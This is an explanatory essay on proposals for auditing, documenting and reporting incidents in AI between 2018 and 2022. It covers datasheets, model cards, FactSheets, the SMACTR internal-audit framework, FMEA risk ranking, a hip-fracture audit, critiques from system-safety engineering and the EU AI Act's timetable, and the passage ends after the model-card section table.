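# Audits, documentation and incident reporting for AI: the proposals of 2018–2022 and their adoption

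## The problem in 2018 and the industries whose procedures were copied

Audits, documentation and incident reports are ways of checking a technology and the people who make it. An auditor compares a product, or the process behind it, with a stated standard. Documentation records what a manufacturer built, how it was tested and its intended use. An incident report describes what went wrong so that others in the industry can avoid repeating it. Aviation, medicine, finance and electronics have relied on such procedures for decades, often because the law requires it. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers proposed versions for artificial intelligence (AI), mainly for machine learning, in which a program (a "model") derives its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer.

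The proposals responded to a gap between what AI organisations promised and what anyone else could check. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, cited a count by the ethics researcher Brent Mittelstadt of at least 63 initiatives that had issued principles for ethical AI. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, reported that over 80 AI organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, had public principles. The two counts cover different things, and neither is a count of companies. The principles tended to agree on fairness, safety, privacy and human control, but they were not binding, and outsiders had few ways to find out whether an organisation kept to them. Brundage and colleagues compared the situation with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the laws, norms and institutions behind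 the aircraft, not because of the maker's publicity about safety.

In 2018, outsiders could study a commercial AI system mostly by sending it inputs and examining the outputs, because the training data and intermediate versions of the model were usually trade secrets. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) recounts how Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces by gender. They found the programs near-perfect on lighter-skinned men, with error rates as high as 33% on darker-skinned women. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that errors of this kind had come to light only after companies put the models to use and the people affected complained. Any documentation that came with a model contained very little information about how well it worked, for whom, or for which purposes.

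### Where each procedure came from

The proposals copied procedures from several industries. Some drew on aviation, which has the best safety record. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) started from the declarations that suppliers of ordinary industrial products write. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) started from aviation and added a model from computer security. The table lists the main proposals with the source industries that their authors name.

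| Proposal | Source | Year | Authors' institutions | Source industries named by the authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets for datasets | Gebru and colleagues | 2018, revised 2020 | Microsoft Research, Google, AI Now Institute, three US universities | Electronics; clinical trials in medicine |
| FactSheets for AI services | Arnold and colleagues | 2018 | IBM Research | Suppliers' declarations of conformity, as in telecommunications and transport |
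| Model cards | Mitchell and colleagues | 2018 | Google, University of Toronto | Electronics; medical reporting standards and clinical trials; vehicle crash tests |
| Internal audit | Raji and colleagues | 2020 | Google, Partnership on AI | Aerospace; medical devices; finance |
| Third-party audit | Brundage and colleagues | 2020 | OpenAI and 29 other organisations | Finance; air travel |
| Bias and safety bounties | Brundage and colleagues | 2020 | As above | Computer security |
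| Incident sharing by developers | Brundage and colleagues | 2020 | As above | Computer security; nuclear industry |
| AI Incident Database | McGregor | 2020 | Partnership on AI, XPRIZE Foundation, Syntiant | Aviation accident records; the public list of software vulnerabilities |

Technology companies fund the Partnership on AI, which appears twice, and govern it jointly with civil-society groups. AI companies employed many of the other authors, so the proposals came largely from within the industry they were meant to check.

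Gebru and colleagues copied the datasheet from electronics, where every component, down to a capacitor, comes with one that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A figure on a capacitor's datasheet has an agreed meaning because the International Electrotechnical Commission, which by its own account draws on close to 20,000 experts, writes standards for how to make and test components. Machine learning had no comparable standards, and Gebru and colleagues acknowledged the consequence, which is that a datasheet does not verify what a dataset contains.

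Mitchell and colleagues used examples from medicine and car safety to argue that test results should be reported separately for each group or condition, and not only as one average, because an average can hide harm. This is called disaggregated evaluation. Drug developers once ran trials with few or no women, and women later received overdoses. Car makers introduced crash-test dummies with female characteristics only after researchers had found that women suffered more serious head injuries in side impacts.

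Arnold and colleagues at IBM considered a wide range of arrangements and chose a mild one, the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a supplier gives written assurance that its product meets a standard. The supplier runs the tests itself, and often no law requires the document. The researchers knew of stricter models, such as the rating of corporate bonds by independent agencies. In the United States, makers of many consumer products may declare their own compliance, but children's products must be tested by a laboratory that the safety regulator accepts. The argument for starting with the voluntary form was that compulsory outside checks may hold back a young industry when nobody has yet got the requirements right. This argument is reasonable, but it also suits a company that sells AI services. The researchers did insist in the same paper that suppliers should not choose their own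 metrics and test conditions, since they might pick flattering ones.

Aerospace and medical devices matter most for the internal audit, a check that a company's own employees carry out before launch. Raji and colleagues took failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) from aerospace. FMEA lists the ways a design can fail, ranks them by risk and assigns remedies. The design history file, the development record that US device makers must keep, came from medical devices, and the internal auditor's free access to people and records came from finance. Raji and colleagues also saw a difficulty in that the older industries write down requirements first and document each step, while AI teams work in quick rounds of revision and may never write the requirements down.

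The idea of bounties, payments to outsiders who report faults, came from computer security. Brundage and colleagues conceded that the analogy with software vulnerabilities is imperfect. McGregor saw a mismatch with aviation too. He argued that aviation accidents share a well-defined setting, whereas people can deploy AI systems almost anywhere, so a catalogue of AI failures has to include kinds of harm that its designers never thought of.

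### Did AI take the methods or only the words?

Some safety engineers and researchers close to them think that AI research adopted their vocabulary but few of their methods. They draw on system safety, a branch of engineering that developed around complex machines and the software that controls them. It treats safety as a property of a whole system, including people and institutions, and holds that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applied this to software that predicts crime. Even if engineers removed every measurable bias from the model, police who already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily would still make more arrests there, and those arrests would become new training data and bring the bias back. Testing the model alone would not reveal this problem. Dobbe judged that such lessons "have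 yet to be absorbed" in both the research literature and the policy proposals of the time.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a workshop paper in circulation since 2020, makes the narrower argument that the vocabulary of AI safety leaves out too much of how accidents happen. Its best example is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while the human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior and step in to prevent such lapses, but US accident investigators found that they rarely did. The investigators gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They listed Uber's weak oversight of its operators, which they traced to an inadequate safety culture, among the contributing factors.

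The most technical version of the charge comes from Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers developed FMEA for hardware. Hardware parts fail at random, from wear or radiation for instance, and engineers can measure how often.
2. Software does not fail like that. A software fault is systematic: it comes from the design, and only a change in the design removes it.
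3. Machine-learning models share this trait and add others, such as behaviour that emerges only at the level of the whole system.
4. FMEA looks at parts, and engineers use it inside a larger framework that covers the system. An AI team that lifts it out of that framework will therefore miss the failures that matter most.

Khlaaf adds that familiar safety terms can give stakeholders "a false sense of safety", because they suggest that a system has properties nobody has established. She recommends a US military standard for system safety as a better base. She also borrows the "operational design domain" from automated driving, which is a description of the conditions in which a system should work. An assessor can use that description to look for hazards. She argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model without such limits, because it has too many possible uses.

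Later criticism is harsher. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a paper about military uses of AI, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and safety organisations of using "substantially revised definitions that hollow out assurance methodologies" for terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming". (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use; red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses.) In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) class audits and documentation that focus on the model as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", a criticism that applies to almost everything in the table.

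Several of the critics also wrote the proposals. Andrew Smart and Deborah Raji shared lead authorship of the internal-audit paper, and Raji also helped write the model-cards paper. Heidy Khlaaf is a listed author on the 2020 report that recommended third-party audits and bounties, although being listed does not imply endorsing all of it. The criticism is therefore hardly a quarrel between engineers who know safety and AI researchers who don't, and some of it looks more like disappointment.

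However, *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a paper on how to define the field, accepts that many of its technical branches can pass as examples of safety engineering. The early proposals were also less naive than the critics' summaries suggest. Arnold and colleagues wrote in 2018 that safe components can make up an unsafe system, which is almost word for word the lesson of system safety. Raji and colleagues warned that risk-based assessments can miss social harm, and drew on system theory to fill the gap. Their FMEA starts from interviews, existing documents and known problems with the data, not measured failure rates, and ranks the problems it finds. Khlaaf's argument about random failure therefore seems to be only a weak objection to it, and her argument about parts and wholes is a stronger one.

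Whether the borrowed procedures work for AI is an empirical question that reading the proposals cannot settle. Kroll and colleagues describe a health-care algorithm whose developers worried explicitly about racial bias but used past spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients in the US spend less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. A datasheet or an internal audit might have caught this if someone with the right knowledge had asked about the choice of target and had the power to stop the launch. The source industries also fail at their own methods, and a faithful copy of aerospace practice would have been just as vulnerable to business pressure. Under such pressure, Boeing suppressed much of the safety work on a new subsystem of its 737 MAX, and fatal crashes followed.

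### Levels of adoption, and three questions

The level of adoption is one of two measures that help distinguish a borrowed method from a borrowed name. A proposal may have been only published, tried once in a pilot or competition, adopted by organisations as a voluntary routine they can drop without penalty, or required by law. These levels measure how far a proposal spread but are a poor guide to its quality, because a legal duty to fill in a form can achieve less than a voluntary audit by a persistent auditor.

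The other basis for comparison is what triggers a procedure, who carries it out, and what follows from a bad result.

In the US, a plan to test an unproven drug on people triggers a review. An ethics board and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, examine the evidence and the trial's design, and the trial cannot start unless they are satisfied. The 2018 FactSheet proposal is less strict. The supplier decides whether to write a FactSheet and runs the tests itself, and a poor result has no consequences beyond how customers react. Uber had somebody to do the checking, but in practice nothing triggered a check.

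The most important law for the top level of adoption is the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force in August 2024. It sorts AI by risk and bans a short list of practices. The heaviest duties, including risk management, technical documentation, logging and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring, credit, education and policing, as well as AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate duties, with additional ones for makers of the most capable models.

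The EU AI Act's first bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties on general-purpose models since August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). As of October 2026, no company has to comply with the high-risk duties yet. The amending law also adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

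## Internal audits before launch: the 2020 framework and who has used it

An internal audit takes place while a company can still change a product or abandon it. Internal auditors can also interview the engineers and study the training data and earlier versions of the model, which outsiders rarely see. Raji and colleagues designed their 2020 framework to use this access. They called the audit process "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and thought AI development needed to slow down.

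In 2020 there were few standards for auditing AI, so Raji and colleagues used the ethical principles that companies had published. For each principle, the auditor asks how the product could violate it and then looks for evidence. This turns a vague promise into a list of things to test. It also means the company sets the standard for its own audit.

### The five stages

The framework is called SMACTR, after the initials of its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection (gathering documents and records), testing and reflection. Raji and colleagues had no real audit to report, so they invented a consultancy, Company X, whose five principles are transparency, justice, safety, responsibility and privacy. One of its clients runs photo booths and wants a model that detects smiles and triggers the camera. Another wants a tool that screens for child abuse, similar to real ones that researchers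 and journalists had already studied.

| Stage | What goes in | Who acts | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements; the company's principles | Auditors and an ethics review board | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Existing records; interviews with staff | Auditors, with help from product and engineering teams | Maps of the people and systems involved; interview findings; a first FMEA |
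| Artifact collection | Model cards, datasheets and design documents | Product and engineering teams supply them; auditors check them | Completed checklist |
| Testing | The collected documents; the risks that the FMEA ranked highest | Auditors | Test results; ethical risk chart |
| Reflection | Test results, compared with the principles | Auditors and engineers | Plan for fixing problems; design history file; summary report |

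During scoping, the auditors read what the product team wants to build and look at similar products elsewhere, but do little work on the system itself. Their social impact assessment covers how severe the harm could be in this setting and what social, economic and cultural effects to expect. A board with varied backgrounds uses it in the ethical review, where they consider who the product is likely to affect. Raji and colleagues took the idea of a board from medical research and wanted it to include people from marginalised groups, who may notice assumptions the developers don't know they have made. The worst outcome for the photo booth seems to be an annoyed or excluded customer, while a wrong answer from the child-abuse tool could lead to a death or the break-up of a family.

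During mapping, the auditors record who worked on which part of the product and interview them, because decisions that look sensible individually can cause a fault together. They also ask about the values behind technical choices. Tuning a model to miss fewer cases usually produces more false alarms, and accuracy figures don't show which error is worse. For the child-abuse tool, false alarms overwhelm staff and may separate families that could have recovered, while a missed case may leave a child injured or dead. The auditors also begin the FMEA at this stage. For the booth, they find that the camera may fail autistic people and people whose culture has different norms about smiling in photographs.

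At the artifact-collection stage, the auditors check which documents exist. They may require the product team to write any that are missing, or write them themselves. The booth's model card warns that someone could misuse the model by treating a smile as a sign of happiness. Company X trains the smile detector on CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. According to the datasheet, the collection has a fair balance of women and men but few people over 45.

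The datasheet also contains a mistake. Raji and colleagues gave the shares as 14.2% lighter-skinned and 85.8% darker-skinned, but the table in their source, *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), has the two figures the other way round. The table must be right about which group is larger, since *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) also found too many light-skinned faces in CelebAMask-HQ, a set of images drawn from CelebA. The exact percentages are less certain, because Merler and colleagues drew on studies that measured skin colour in different ways. The error matters because Company X later plans to add photographs of under-represented groups. An auditor who trusted the datasheet would add more light-skinned faces and make the bias worse. The checklist would not catch the error, because the datasheet exists and every field is filled in.

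Auditors do most of the hands-on work in the testing stage. They use adversarial testing, choosing inputs that seem likely to make the system fail. For the booth, they might use images designed to confuse the smile detector. They find that it works less well for some under-represented groups, which puts the justice principle at risk, and that it handles face data, which puts privacy at risk. For the child-abuse tool, they run a range of user profiles through the model to see whether it has learned to associate risk with race or poverty.

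In the reflection stage, auditors and engineers agree on what to change. Company X could retrain the smile detector on more varied faces, leave the automatic trigger off until a customer agrees to it, and assure customers that it stores their photographs safely. The auditors also consider unintended uses of the product. For example, a booth owner might start counting smiles to measure customer satisfaction. After the changes, Company X can approve the booth. For the child-abuse case, Raji and colleagues say only that the company may stall or cancel the project.

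### What the borrowed tools do

Aerospace engineers use design checklists to remind themselves of important questions and unusual cases. A checklist can become a formality, so Raji and colleagues advised auditors to avoid yes-or-no questions and ask teams to describe how they assessed a risk. They also thought the items should relate to real failures. In their framework, though, the checklist serves mainly to confirm that the expected documents exist and that the team took the expected steps.

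Traceability, also from aerospace, is the ability to follow a requirement from its source through the design to the finished product. It is hard to apply to machine learning. Suppose the booth is required to recognise smiles equally well at all ages. No engineer can point to the part of the model that meets this requirement, because the behaviour comes from a very large number of values learned from data. The origin of the data may also be unclear, and changing one part of it can alter results everywhere. The framework therefore traces human decisions instead. Someone who reads the file later should be able to work out who chose the dataset and why, even if nobody can explain how the model recognises a smile.

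The most demanding source was the regulation of medical devices. As Raji and colleagues described it in 2020, US law required device makers to follow "design controls", documented procedures for every stage of development. The maker had to show that the finished device suited its intended use and that the design had reduced foreseeable risks as far as reasonably practicable. The controls were stricter for riskier uses, with a tongue depressor in the lowest risk class and a deep brain implant in the highest. The same reasoning applies to AI, since an algorithm that finds cats in photographs becomes a much riskier product when a hospital uses it to find tumours.

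The design history file is the evidence that a maker followed these controls. It contains the design's requirements, reviews, tests and changes, along with a hazard analysis that the maker updates as new risks appear. Raji and colleagues proposed an "algorithmic design history file" that would hold every document from the five stages and form the basis of the final report. The contents of the file carried over well, but US law required device makers to keep the file, while Company X can stop keeping one at any time.

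### How an FMEA ranks risks

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes how the ranking works. The analyst goes through the parts of a system, or the steps of a process, and scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 on how severe its effect is, how often its cause is likely to occur, and how likely existing checks are to detect it. The analyst multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number", and the team deals with the highest numbers first.

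On the detection scale, a 10 has to mean that the checks will probably miss the fault. The 2022 paper reverses the scale, which would push easily detected faults to the top of the list. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) gives it correctly.

Here is how this might look for the photo booth, with invented scores:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Priority number |
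|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera fires while a customer is talking and wastes a shot | 2 | 9 | 8 | 144 |
| Camera does not respond to some customers' smiles | 6 | 5 | 4 | 120 |
| Stored photographs of customers leak | 9 | 2 | 6 | 108 |

According to this ranking, the team should fix the wasted shots first and the leak last, which is clearly wrong. This happens because the formula multiplies ranks as if they were measurements. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but the formula treats it as twice as bad, which nobody has shown. A low score on one scale can also offset a high score on another. A fatal but rare failure might score 10 × 2 × 6, and a constant nuisance 2 × 10 × 6, and both come to 120. Such ties are common, because the thousand possible combinations of scores give only 120 different products. A careful team would look at the most severe failures first, whatever their priority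 number, and use the number only to order the rest.

The ethical risk chart in the 2020 framework avoids the multiplication. The auditor considers how likely and how severe a failure is and labels the risk "high", "mid" or "low". This is cruder but avoids false precision. However, Raji and colleagues gave a clear rule only for failures that are both likely and dangerous. The leak, which is dangerous but unlikely, and the wasted shot, which is likely but harmless, could both be rated "mid", and the chart would not help the auditor choose between them. It also leaves out how easily a failure can be detected, although an unnoticed fault can do harm for a long time.

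The auditor estimates the likelihood of failure from how often the system failed in adversarial testing, where the inputs were chosen to make it fail. If the smile detector gets 30 out of 100 such images wrong, it will probably fail much less often with ordinary customers. To find out how often, the auditor would also need to test it on a representative sample of customers.

### The missing threshold

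Raji and colleagues note that in aerospace engineering, the maximum failure probability for critical aircraft systems is one in a billion per hour of use. A design that exceeds this limit is unacceptable, however good the reasons for building it.

The AI framework sets no limit on how much results may differ between groups. Suppose the booth recognises 98% of smiles in one group of customers and 91% in another. The auditors can record the gap, connect it to the justice principle and recommend more training data. If retraining raises the lower figure to 95%, the framework gives them no way to decide whether that is enough. Raji and colleagues pointed out that engineers would ask how close to equal the results had to be, and suggested that standards for ethical risks could develop as they had for safety.

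The 2020 framework set no numerical limit, and a single limit would have been too strict for some products and too loose for others. A gap that hardly matters in a photo booth could be unacceptable in a hospital. But the framework could have included a step in which the company writes down its own limit for each product before testing begins. Without that step, managers can look at the results first and then decide that they are good enough.

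The framework also starts after somebody has decided to carry out an audit. Raji and colleagues left the choice of which products to audit to each industry and organisation. They therefore gave detailed instructions for the audit itself, but very few on when a company must do one or what must follow from a bad result.

### Who has used the framework

Citations of this work are much easier to find than uses of it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a copy of the paper on file (Raji and Smart, 2021), apparently as a response to a request for comments on its planned AI risk guidance. This shows that the paper reached policymakers, but not that anyone carried out an audit. Similarly, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains FMEA and describes the research by Rismani and colleagues as background to a discussion of safety engineering.

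Most of the people who wrote the framework worked at Google, but public evidence that the company ran the full audit on one of its own products is hard to find. VentureBeat's *Google researchers release audit framework to close AI accountability gap* reported that Google Cloud was using model cards for some of its models. Model cards are one of the documents that the auditors collect, and a company can publish them without any audit. The original paper calls its procedure "validated", but both of its cases are hypothetical.

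#### The hip-fracture detector

The best-documented use of the framework comes from medicine. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapted the five stages for health care. Its auditor focuses on patient safety and fair treatment, whereas the 2020 framework starts from a company's principles. The paper includes instructions for hospitals as well as developers. A hospital cannot change the model, but it can decide when to use it and avoid using it for patients for whom it is known to fail. Medicine also has the advantage that researchers may already know how often human experts make mistakes at the same task. That error rate is not a threshold, but the auditor can compare the model with it.

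In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays. They had trained it on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. On 400 other images from the same hospital, the model scored 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists, where 1 means rating every fracture as more suspicious than every healthy hip and 0.5 is no better than chance. On 81 images from Stanford University's hospital in California, the model scored 0.980.

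Many studies would have stopped at these excellent results, but the team then defined the model's intended use, carried out an FMEA and compared results for different kinds of patients and fractures. A radiologist also reviewed every error in the 400 images. The evaluation showed that the model made more mistakes on abnormal bones, such as those of patients with Paget's disease, a disorder that deforms bone.

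The images from Stanford revealed a different problem. The model gives every X-ray a number and reports a fracture if the number is above a cut-off, which the team had set in advance. At this cut-off, the model's sensitivity, the share of real fractures it catches, fell. A high overall score can hide this drop because the score depends on how the model ranks the images, not on where the cut-off lies. A hospital that installed the model without adjusting the cut-off could have missed fractures.

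*Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022), a Lancet Digital Health editorial on the study, credits the audit with finding the drop in sensitivity. That seems too generous, since the finding came from testing the model on images from another hospital, which researchers can do without an audit. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that only around a third of studies include such a test. The errors on abnormal bones are better evidence for the audit, because a review of individual mistakes is meant to find patterns of this kind. However, the team compared groups only descriptively and did not test the differences for statistical significance.

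The study shows that researchers can carry out this kind of audit and learn something useful from it, but it is a weaker test of whether an internal audit can restrain a company. The people who built the model also audited it, and Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who led the study, helped write the medical framework. The team had no outside funding and was evaluating the model before any clinical use. A company with a launch date and investors would be under much more pressure to overlook a bad result. Liu and colleagues value FMEA as a way to make people think critically, but they warn that clinical FMEAs can be incomplete and hard to reproduce, and they do not expect FMEA to settle whether a system is acceptable.

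#### FMEA without the rest of the audit

Other researchers have studied FMEA on its own. In mid-2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies whose job was to manage the social and ethical risks of AI. They spent about five minutes introducing FMEA, using a car tyre as the example, and ten minutes discussing it. They did the same for system theoretic process analysis (STPA), a newer method for examining how people and machines control one another and identifying when a control action could be unsafe.

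The interviewees liked the structure that both methods offered, and a few said that FMEA resembled exercises they already did. But some did not know how to divide a large model into functions, since its abilities are spread throughout the network. One researcher said that for some future risks it was impossible to tell whether the likelihood was 10% or 90%, which makes an occurrence score close to a guess. A product manager thought that the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire a new kind of person. These are first impressions from people without training in safety engineering, and the study does not show that any of the six companies adopted FMEA.

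The 2023 study tried both methods on systems that generate images from text. Rismani and colleagues held workshops with 15 artists, interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such systems, and then did the analyses themselves. They examined six steps for filtering training data and found 22 ways the filters could fail, 12 of them with clear social or ethical consequences. Most were fairly predictable, such as a filter that lets sexual images through. A less obvious one was that a filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. The system would then not work properly for artists from those groups who used these words.

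STPA found the problem with new words that FMEA had found, and some problems that FMEA had missed. In one, the team responsible for ethical risks sends its filtering requirements to the product team too late for anyone to use them. An analyst who checks the filters one by one is unlikely to notice this, because no filter has failed. This fits Khlaaf's criticism that FMEA looks at parts and can miss failures of the whole system. The evidence is limited, because the same researcher led both analyses and the team described them as illustrations, not full safety assessments. Each method took only 10 to 12 hours at each of the three stages the team studied.

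The clearest recent signs of practical use come from companies that build machines. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from the self-driving truck developer Torc, presents a version of FMEA for machine learning. It mentions an earlier FMEA of an AI classifier, from 2019, that also concerned automated driving. A 2026 follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action*, reports applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. It rewrites the criteria for severity, occurrence and detection to suit machine learning. It also adds an opening step in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system, which is more or less what Khlaaf said FMEA needed. The paper calls the method proven, but that is its developers' own judgement. The applications also concern machines that can injure people, a risk more familiar to safety engineers than discrimination or privacy.

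#### Internal audit in standards

The kind of internal audit that has become routine is more general than the one in the 2020 framework. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. To conform, an organisation must audit itself at planned intervals, choose impartial auditors and report the results to managers. The wording of these requirements closely follows older ISO standards for quality and information security, so the 2020 framework probably had little influence on them.

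ISO/IEC 42001 and the 2020 framework differ mainly in what the auditor examines. An ISO audit examines the management system, meaning the organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures, while an audit under the 2020 framework tests the product itself. Company X could pass the ISO audit by having and following a procedure for assessing the effects of its products, even if the auditors never tested the smile detector. The ISO standard does have the advantage of requiring audits on a schedule.

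NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, also from 2023, is voluntary guidance. It recommends that regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. This is close to what Raji and colleagues proposed, although NIST does not prescribe their five stages.

### Can employees audit their employer?

An internal auditor who finds a serious fault has to report it to people who pay her salary and may want the product to launch. Raji and colleagues accept that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit. They advise auditors to be aware of their own and the organisation's biases, so that the audit does not turn into reputation management. This is good advice but a weak safeguard, because an auditor can be aware of the pressure and still give in to it.

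Their other, better reply is that internal audits have helped control risk in finance, aviation and pharmaceuticals, but as one part of a larger system of checks that includes regulators. This is a sensible defence of internal audits in general, but it also implies that a company should not rely on them alone, and in 2020 most AI companies had few other checks.

Raji and colleagues also hoped that a fixed procedure would protect the auditor. They cite surveys of tax compliance, which found that companies are more willing to accept an audit's results if the method is established and vetted. A set procedure probably helps an honest auditor defend an unwelcome finding, since she can show that she did not invent the test to target a colleague. It is less useful if managers accept the finding and launch anyway. In finance, the head of internal audit decides how much evidence is enough, and in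 many large companies also reports to a committee of the board. Under the 2020 framework, the auditors present their findings to the company's leaders and the product team, but cannot stop a launch.

The interviews from 2022 suggest that this lack of power is a practical problem. Four of the six companies had formal teams or programmes for ethical review, but interviewees told Rismani and colleagues that reviews could be optional and that reviewers might have no authority to act on what they found. The ethicists and social scientists often worked outside the product teams, which freed them from the pressure to launch but meant they had to persuade those teams to change anything. One researcher explained that a product team might agree with a recommendation and still not act on it, because it didn't help the team meet the goals on which the company judged it.

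Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two of the framework's authors, led Google's ethical AI team, and their departures show how exposed such employees can be. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies. Neither dispute was about an internal audit, so they are not evidence that Google suppressed one. But an internal auditor would have been in much the same position, and the framework contains no protection for an auditor who falls out with management.

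Raji and colleagues intended internal audits to supplement outside scrutiny, not replace it. They expected the documents from an internal audit to help outside auditors see more of the system than its outputs. This works only if the company is willing to share the documents, which the framework does not require.

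## Datasheets, model cards and FactSheets: what each document records

An AI product can fail because of its data, its model, or the way a company combines several models into one service. In 2018 researchers proposed datasheets to describe datasets, model cards to describe trained models, and FactSheets to describe services that customers use over the internet. A company that makes a smile-detecting photo booth could write a datasheet for its training photographs and a model card for the smile detector. If it also sold smile detection to other booth makers as an online service, it could write a FactSheet for that service.

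### Datasheets

The questions in a datasheet follow a dataset from the first idea to its upkeep after release. Gebru and colleagues arranged them in seven groups:

1. Motivation: why the creators made the dataset, and who paid for it.
2. Composition: what it contains, which groups of people appear in it, and any known errors or gaps.
3. Collection process: how the creators obtained the data, what they paid the workers who collected it, and whether the people in it knew and agreed.
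4. Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling: what the creators changed or removed, and whether they kept the original data.
5. Uses: which tasks the dataset suits, and which it does not.
6. Distribution: who may have the dataset, and on what terms.
7. Maintenance: who will correct and update it, and how to reach them.

Dataset creators should read all the questions before they collect anything, then answer each group at the matching stage of the work. For example, they describe the contents once collection is complete and settle maintenance plans before release. A team that reads the question about consent early can still ask people before gathering their photographs, rather than copying a million from websites and then having to record that it did not ask. This advice may be hard to enforce, since *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) describes documentation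 as mainly looking back at existing data.

Gebru and colleagues revised the questions for about two years and tested them with product teams at two large US technology companies. After watching the teams, they reworded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. For instance, a creator who claims that a sample represents a larger population must also explain how this was checked. The first draft had a separate section on law and ethics, but teams were more likely to answer such questions when they came up at the relevant stage of the work. Lawyers also reviewed the draft, and on their advice the researchers replaced direct questions about regulatory compliance with factual questions relevant to it. Developers can answer these without making a legal judgment, which is left to the reader.

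Although software could fill in parts of a datasheet, such as the number of images, Gebru and colleagues rejected automation because they wanted dataset creators to think about what they were doing and perhaps change it.

The 2020 version of the paper includes a sample datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 news photographs for research on face recognition. According to the sample, 77.5% of the people are male, 83.5% are White, and only 1.57% are 20 or younger. A developer who wants to recognise schoolchildren can see from this that the dataset is unsuitable. Gebru and colleagues took these figures, which the dataset's creators had not published, from a later study in which crowd workers judged age, gender and race from the photographs. The sample also records that the people pictured did not give consent and lists ethical review as "Unknown".

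The sample also has weaknesses. It gives the number of people as 5,749 in one place and 5,649 in another. The higher figure must be right, because 1,680 people with several photographs and 4,069 with one add up to 5,749. The slip is harmless, though experts wrote this sample to show how the job should be done. More worryingly, the sample puts the risk of harm at "minimal" because the photographs were already public. But a face-recognition program that developers build and test mostly on White men may work badly for everyone else, wherever the photographs came from. Readers can infer this from the demographic figures, but the sample doesn't point it out. The final version of the paper, from 2021, leaves this sample out and keeps one for a set of film reviews.

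#### Related documents for datasets

Two similar proposals, data statements and the dataset nutrition label, date from the same year. Barclay, Taylor and colleagues (2020) summarise both in *A Framework for Fostering Transparency in Shared Artificial Intelligence Models*. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed data statements for language datasets. A data statement identifies the speakers, the annotators who labelled the text and the curators who chose it. It has a long form and a short one for papers that use the data. The dataset nutrition label, modelled on food labels, consists of modules that a creator can add or leave out. Software generates some modules, such as statistics about the data, but it cannot determine from a photograph whether the person pictured agreed to its use.

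Open questions also have a drawback, because their answers are hard to compare. *TEDI* (2025) instead uses 143 narrow questions that each have a consistent, checkable answer. The project's researchers applied them to the documentation of more than 100 datasets and concluded that many popular datasets fell below minimum ethical standards. However, a list of narrow questions gives a creator less reason to mention a problem that the list leaves out.

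### Model cards

Mitchell and colleagues wanted a model card to be one or two pages long. It has nine sections:

| Section | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who made the model and when; its version, type and licence |
| Intended use | Suitable uses and users, and uses to avoid |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect the results |
| Metrics | The error measures and cut-offs, with reasons for choosing them |
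| Evaluation data | What the test data are, and why the developer chose them |
| Training data | The same details if possible, otherwise a basic outline |
| Quantitative analyses | Test results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, and steps to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing, and advice to users |

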